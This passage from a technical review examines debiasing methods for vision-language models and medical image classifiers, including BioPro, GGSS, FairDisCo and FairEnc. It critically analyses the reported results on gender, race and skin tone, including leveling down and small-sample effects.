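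4. If the distance is below a threshold δ, remove both directions. Otherwise, leave the embedding alone.

To set the threshold, the researchers used half of a set of COCO photographs that annotators had labeled as showing a person's gender (10,780 images) or leaving it unclear (3,410). They fitted a skewed bell curve to the distances in each group and chose the δ that maximizes

(share of unclear images below δ) + λ × (share of clear images above δ)

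A larger λ should lower the threshold and protect more images that clearly show gender. But in the published results, captions of both kinds of image lost more gendered words as λ rose from 2 to 4, so the experiments may have applied the weight differently from the formula.

The table shows how many captions contained a gendered word in the other half of the photographs:

| Model and method | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
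| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.2% | 80.3% |
| with an instruction to avoid guessing | 16.3% | 54.9% |
| with BioPro, no threshold | 20.3% | 61.9% |
| with BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| with BioPro, no threshold | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| with BioPro | 12.3% | 64.1% |

Lin and colleagues give no error rate for the threshold, but these figures indicate how often it fails. A net 18.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions for clear images lost their gendered words without the threshold, compared with 11.5% with it, so the threshold prevented only about 37% of the unwanted changes. On LLaVA-NeXT it prevented half. For unclear images, it kept about four-fifths of the improvement on both models. The measure accepts any gendered word, so calling a woman "a man" would count as preserving her gender.

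For image generation, BioPro finds the gender directions from pairs of prompts. It uses no threshold because only 0.2% of images contradicted a gender stated in the prompt. Projection alone had almost no effect on neutral prompts. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, the more common gender's average share fell from 93.2% to 92.1%. A picture of a person nearly always shows some gender, and without a cue from the prompt the generator still usually produced the more common one. BioPro therefore also pushes the embedding towards the under-represented gender, which lowered the share to 67.8% and accounted for most of the improvement.

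### Steering models that answer questions about images

Models such as LLaVA turn an image into many embeddings, called visual tokens, which cover different parts of the picture. Removing a direction equally from all of them also edits tokens for the background. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each token separately. It estimates the race subspace from 400 real photographs in which only the face had been edited, and the gender subspace from 240 of these. It then rotates each token away from the chosen subspace without changing the token's length, and rotates tokens with a large component in the subspace further than others.

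They tested four models on three tasks. Two tasks measured differences between races: answering multiple-choice questions about a person's salary or education, and choosing which of two versions of a person earns more. The third, telling nurses from doctors, measured a difference between genders. The researchers estimated the gender subspace from photographs of cooks, lawyers and teachers, so this task also tested whether the method transferred to new occupations. On LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, the gap between women and men in correct answers fell from 60 to 2.5 points.

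The table shows the average reduction in bias. For the last column, the steering strength was chosen using half of the people and tested on the other half, and then the halves were swapped.

| Model | Main result | Strength chosen on other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% | 27% and 34% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 90% | 51% and 50% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 80% | 78% and 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60% | 34% and 41% |

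The main results are therefore optimistic for three of the four models, although bias fell in every test. Accuracy on MMStar, a general test of visual reasoning, stayed within 0.6 points of the original. INLP, adapted to the same layer, lowered Pixtral's MMStar score by 6.1 points when it targeted race. Rotating tokens by different amounts added little on average. A version that projected every token equally but preserved each token's length reduced bias by 53% to 90%, compared with 55% to 90% for the full method.

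Sun and colleagues also asked the steered Qwen model to identify each person's race or gender. The measure of racial bias is zero when the answers about salary and education have the same distribution for every race.

| Steering strength | Race recognized | Racial bias | Gender recognized | Nurse/doctor gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.0% | 14.7 | 97.5% | 40.0 points |
| 0.5 | 76.2% | 6.5 | 96.3% | 37.5 points |
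| 1.5 (used for the main result) | 20.0% | 5.1 | 42.5% | 17.5 points |

At the strength used for the main result, the model did no better than chance at identifying race among five categories, and worse than chance at identifying gender between two. The moderate setting removed more than half of the racial bias while the model could still recognize race. The same setting barely reduced gender bias, which fell substantially only at a strength where the model could no longer recognize gender reliably. Sun and colleagues recommend moderate steering, or none, for tasks that need the attribute, such as clinical documentation.

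## Skin tone, race and sex in medical images

Clinicians sometimes need to know a patient's sex, age or race, so removing that information from a medical image can do harm. The problem is harder than in face classification because a protected attribute can affect both how common a disease is and how it looks.

### Lesions on light and dark skin

Inflammation that looks red on light skin may look purple or brown on dark skin, where brown lesions also stand out less. Du, Hers and colleagues (2022), in *FairDisCo*, note that a lesion's color is critical for diagnosis but also reveals skin type.

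Suppose healthy skin reflects 60% of light in one patient and 30% in another, and both have a lesion that reflects 20%. The contrast between lesion and skin is 40 percentage points in the first patient and 10 in the second. If a classifier trained on light skin learned to ignore contrasts below 20 points, it would miss the second lesion. Classifying by brightness alone would also fail, because a patch that reflects 30% is a dark spot on the first patient and healthy skin on the second. An encoder could use the surrounding skin to interpret the lesion and then discard the skin tone, but only if it had learned how the disease looks on both skin tones.

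In the HAM set of skin lesion images, *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) found that measures based on skin color alone covered a narrow range, while measures that included the contrast between lesion and skin covered a much wider one. Most of those images show the two lightest skin types, so they provide little evidence about dark skin.

Existing diagnostic software tends to do worse on dark skin. The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* puts the average difference in AUC at 0.07. Most such comparisons use the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to sun. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone.

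### FairDisCo's results by skin type

FairDisCo uses adversarial training to try to remove skin type from the embedding while keeping the information needed for diagnosis. Du and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls together images with the same diagnosis regardless of skin type, because removing skin type might otherwise also remove lesion color.

They first used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 16,000 clinical photographs with skin-type labels, and sorted the images into benign tumors, malignant tumors and non-tumor conditions. The last row of the table gives the share of each skin type's images that show non-tumor conditions, which is the accuracy of a classifier that always answers "non-tumor".

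| | I (lightest) | II | III | IV | V | VI (darkest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 82.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 88.3% |
| FairDisCo | 84.5% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| Always "not a tumor" | 69.6% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 83.5% |

Accuracy is higher on dark skin here, the reverse of the usual pattern. Du and colleagues suggest that this is due to differences between the two websites that supplied the photographs, harder cases in some skin types, and unreliable results for the smallest groups. The mix of conditions probably matters too. A model with plain training is 13 points more accurate than always giving the same answer on type I, but only 5 points more accurate on type VI, so its higher accuracy on type VI doesn't mean that it classifies conditions better on dark skin.

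FairDisCo raised accuracy on five of the six types, by at most 1.5 points. Accuracy on type VI fell by the equivalent of one image out of about 120. Another score divides the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's and averages the result over the three categories. It rose more, from 67.9% to 75.6%. But the test set had only seven malignant images of type VI, so one image changes that group's true positive rate for malignant images by 14 points.

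The second dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 656 photographs with diagnoses that pathologists confirmed. The task was to tell malignant from non-malignant lesions:

| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 83.8% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| Reweighting | 81.1% | 78.4% | 88.6% |
| FairDisCo | 83.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% |

The test set had 132 images, 44 of them of skin types V–VI. FairDisCo's improvement in accuracy over plain training was one image (36 of the 44 correct instead of 35). Reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of skin type and diagnosis, got four more of the images of dark skin right and four fewer of the others.

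Small groups like these are common in dermatology. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) pooled Fitzpatrick17k and DDI and kept only clear benign and malignant cases. Types V–VI made up 135 of the 1,746 remaining images from Fitzpatrick17k and 81 of the 364 from DDI.

### Retests and synthetic skin

In *MIFR*, Njih, Fodjo and colleagues (2026) retested FairDisCo and PatchAlign, a method that matches parts of an image with clinical descriptions, on distinguishing melanomas, moles and basal cell carcinomas. Their own method, also called MIFR, has one encoder for ordinary photographs and another for magnified dermoscopic images. It is trained to give both pictures of a lesion similar embeddings and to hide skin type. The accuracy gap is the highest accuracy for any skin type minus the lowest.

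| Method | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy gap | Accuracy, external data | Accuracy gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 93.1% | 6.9 points | 75.3% | 20.7 points |
| FairDisCo | 93.8% | 7.7 points | 78.4% | 14.8 points |
| PatchAlign | 93.8% | 9.9 points | 75.0% | 7.6 points |
| MIFR | 93.3% | 5.4 points | 85.1% | 14.1 points |

FairDisCo and PatchAlign had wider gaps than plain training on familiar data but narrower gaps on the external dataset. A version of MIFR that was not designed to hide skin type had the smallest gap on familiar data, 2.7 points, but its accuracy fell to 90.4%. Njih and colleagues report gaps but not the accuracy for each skin type, so a narrower gap could mean that the worst group improved or that the best one declined.

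Showing a classifier each disease on many skin tones is an alternative to hiding skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes an evaluation on diverse images by Daneshjou and colleagues, in which further training on selected images reduced the gap between skin tones. Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, made such images artificially. They used an image generator to replace the lesions in DDI photographs with healthy skin, pasted real lesions onto the results, and generated further examples of each disease on light, medium and dark skin. They then trained one classifier on real photographs and another on synthetic images alone, and tested both on real ones:

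| Training images | Light | Medium | Dark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Synthetic | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on the worst group, medium skin, rose by 9.5 points, while accuracy on dark skin fell by 3.7 points. Overall accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 83.8% for FairDisCo in the same tests, and rose to 90.9% with further training on real photographs. The 9.5-point gain is better evidence of improvement for the worst group than any FairDisCo result. However, plain training was least accurate on medium skin in these tests and on dark skin in Du and colleagues' test, so the worst group depends on the network and the sample.

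### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, although skin color isn't visible in them and radiologists generally assume that nobody can identify race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to make this prediction. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals not used in training, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

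The researchers then looked for an explanation by degrading the X-rays and by training models on other information about the patients:

| Information available | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

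None of the explanations tested accounted for the networks' ability to identify race from X-rays. Removing the brightest pixels, which show bone, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole. Networks still did better than chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels, and they did well on images filtered so heavily that people could not make out any anatomy. Blurring or covering part of an X-ray therefore can't be relied on to hide race.

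A network that appears to predict race might instead be identifying the hospital or scanner. Gichoya and colleagues tested this by training networks on X-rays from a single hospital and a single type of equipment, and the networks still predicted race well. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately, and their race predictions generalized poorly. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The X-ray result may therefore not hold for every kind of scan.

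### Encoding an attribute and using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race. A network trained only to diagnose disease might not encode race, or might encode it without using it. Suppose an embedding has two entries, one for signs of disease and one for sex, and the final layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe can recover sex perfectly from this embedding, but changing the sex entry never changes the diagnosis.

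In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker and colleagues found that the embeddings of disease classifiers differ between demographic groups, but noted that this doesn't show that a model uses the demographic information. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues report in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that these embeddings predicted demographics far less well than those of a network trained for that task. They add that the word "encode" can mislead, because an embedding that contains only signs of disease can still predict a patient's group if the disease is more common in that group.

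However, models that encode protected attributes more strongly do tend to be less fair. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from Boston. They measured how well a linear probe could predict age, race or sex from each model's embeddings, and compared this with the model's differences in error rates between groups. In five combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between these measures ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. This is evidence, but not proof, that some models use the attributes they encode, because differences in disease or image quality between groups could raise both measures.

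### The argument against invariant models

If encoding often accompanies unfairness, a developer might require that a model encode nothing about a patient's group. Petersen and colleagues argue against this requirement, which they call representation invariance:

1. An embedding reveals nothing about a patient's group only if embeddings have the same distribution in every group.
2. A model that uses such an embedding must predict disease equally often in every group.
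3. Many diseases are more common in one group, as breast cancer is in women, so the model must misdiagnose some patients.
4. Matching the distributions only among patients with the same diagnosis avoids this problem. But one diagnosis can cover several subtypes and degrees of severity, whose mix may differ between groups.
5. Matching them therefore requires the encoder to treat similar patients differently according to their group.
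6. The match holds only for the dataset on which developers established it.
7. Developers can equalize error rates without matching the embeddings.

They conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. The first three premises describe the familiar conflict between demographic parity and accuracy. The fifth is less obvious, but an example shows how it works. Suppose half of the sick patients in one group have a severity of 4 and half have 6, while in another group half have 6 and half have 8. To match the groups, an encoder that preserves the order of severity must give a 4 in the first group the same embedding as a 6 in the second, and a 6 in the first group the same embedding as an 8 in the second. Patients with a severity of 6 then receive different predictions depending on their group.

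Matching within each diagnosis also conflicts with calibration. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks match how often the disease occurs, so that 20% of the group's patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. Suppose the disease affects 40% of one group and 20% of another, and a certain score is twice as common among sick patients as among healthy ones in both groups. The odds of disease at that score are 2 × 0.4/0.6 in the first group and 2 × 0.2/0.8 in the second. These odds correspond to risks of 57% and 33%, so no single predicted risk can be right for both groups.

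Petersen and colleagues also consider counterfactual fairness. Applying it to a chest X-ray would require deciding whether changing a patient's sex means changing torso shape, organ size, tissue distribution or the way the disease appears. They see a possible benefit in letting the model encode such traits. It might learn only the physical differences that matter for a diagnosis, on a continuous scale, which could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than fixed categories do.

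The fourth premise depends on the disease, so developers would have to check it for each task. The argument is against strict invariance, but Petersen and colleagues accept that a milder penalty, which only discourages embeddings from being unnecessarily predictive of a group, may help.

### Shortcuts that fail at another hospital

The strongest reply is that a model may use a patient's group as a shortcut for local conditions such as the hospital, the scanner or access to care. Suppose patients from one group come to a hospital only when they are very ill, so 40% of them have a disease, compared with 20% of other patients. When an image is uninformative, an accurate model trained there predicts a risk of 40% for the first group and 20% for everyone else. At a second hospital, where both groups have equal access to care and 20% of each have the disease, the model would still predict 40% for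 the first group, twice the true risk. A model that couldn't identify the group would not make this mistake.

Yang and colleagues tested whether fairness carries over between hospitals. One model, trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no signs of disease, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate on Stanford's images. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. For models trained in Boston, they measured the correlation between fairness there and fairness on other hospitals' images in 16 combinations of task and attribute. The correlation ranged from −0.50 to 0.98 and was negative in five combinations, meaning that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

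They then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the protected attribute gave smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Among the training methods they compared, an adversarial method called DANN had the smallest average gap on outside data. The p-values they report for these comparisons, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the evidence because they appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the 42 results.

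This supports reducing how much a model encodes about a protected attribute, but not strict invariance, since the models that did best still encoded some information about the attribute. Yang and colleagues say that a model should not lose all reliance on an attribute that helps cause the disease, as sex does in breast cancer. Even on data from the same source as the training data, for X-rays with no signs of disease, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration and lower average precision.

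### Leveling down and the MEDFAIR comparison

A method can close the gap between two groups without helping either, for example by making a model miss a disease in men as often as it already does in women. Philosophers call this leveling down. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) cites earlier work showing that large vision networks usually reach equality by doing worse on the better-off group, and often end up worse on both. For diagnosis, it suggests max-min fairness, which judges a model by its performance on the group it performs worst on.

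MEDFAIR compares plain training with ten other methods on ten medical datasets, including chest X-rays, brain scans, retinal images and skin photographs. The ten include resampling, a separate final layer for each group, adversarial training and Sarhan and colleagues' orthogonal codes. Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models and ranked the methods on every combination of dataset and protected attribute. None of the ten was significantly better than plain training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups, whether the test images came from the original dataset or another one.

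A ranking test can miss small gains or gains on a few datasets, so a lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that every method is useless. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and doesn't use group labels, ranked first on overall and worst-group AUC. It sometimes improved results for every group while widening the gap between them, so it looks better under max-min fairness than under a measure of equality.

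The method of choosing among trained models had a clearer effect. Developers usually keep the model with the best overall score on validation data. Zong and colleagues instead considered only the models where no group could do better without another doing worse, and kept the one with the best worst-group AUC. Under plain training, this significantly improved worst-group results without significantly lowering overall AUC.

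Yang and colleagues' results look more favorable to fairness methods. With plain training, the rates of missed enlarged hearts in the oldest and youngest adults differed by about 20 points, and some fairness methods closed this gap with similar overall AUC. The two studies measured different things. Unlike AUC, the rate of missed cases depends on the threshold for a positive result, so a method can close a gap in missed cases without improving how well the model ranks patients in either group.

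Linear methods have been tested less on medical images. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Liu, Cai and Niranjan (2023) took features of chest X-rays from a pretrained network and found the direction that best separated patients by disease, then the direction at right angles to it that best separated them by sex. Reducing the features to these directions shrank the difference between women and men for fluid around the lungs and raised average AUC by 8.8%. They don't report AUC for each sex, so one sex may have gained much more than the other.

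### FairEnc and glaucoma

In a glaucoma study, the same method produced both a gain for every group and a loss for every group. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, trained a version of CLIP on retinal images and clinical notes, which often state a patient's age, sex or race. They used a language model to rewrite each note without these details, and then with random ones, and trained the text encoder to give all versions similar embeddings. For the images, they used adversarial training and a penalty on mutual information to reduce how much the encoder's output depended on race, gender, ethnicity or language.

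They tested FairEnc on Harvard-FairVLMed, the dataset used for training, and on FairFundus, a new set of 1,158 images from Egypt. The Egyptian images came from a different type of camera, so the researchers trained a new linear classifier on the embeddings. The table gives the AUC for each group:

| Dataset and group | CLIP | FairEnc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard, Asian | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Harvard, Black | 70.2% | 74.6% |
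| Harvard, White | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| FairFundus, women | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| FairFundus, men | 72.9% | 70.0% |
| FairFundus, under 30 | 81.0% | 73.5% |
| FairFundus, 30 to 60 | 71.0% | 66.6% |
| FairFundus, over 60 | 71.8% | 68.9% |

On the Harvard images, performance improved for every racial group, and most for the worst-performing group. The benefit was smaller when the researchers also trained a linear classifier on these images. With that classifier, overall AUC rose by 2 points, but AUC for patients whose language was neither English nor Spanish, the lowest-scoring group, stayed at 61.1%. Without it, AUC for Hispanic patients rose from 62.2% to 65.1%, but the equalized odds gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients widened from 6.9 to 11.0 points.

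On the Egyptian images, FairEnc had the smallest fairness gaps of any method tested. The demographic parity gap between women and men fell from 2.2 to 1.1 points, and the gap between age groups fell from 4.2 to 1.9. But AUC fell for every group, including the worst-performing one, which is leveling down. The size of the loss is uncertain because FairEnc's overall AUC varied by about 3.5 points between runs. Even so, a hospital that compared only fairness gaps would have chosen a model that was less accurate for every group.
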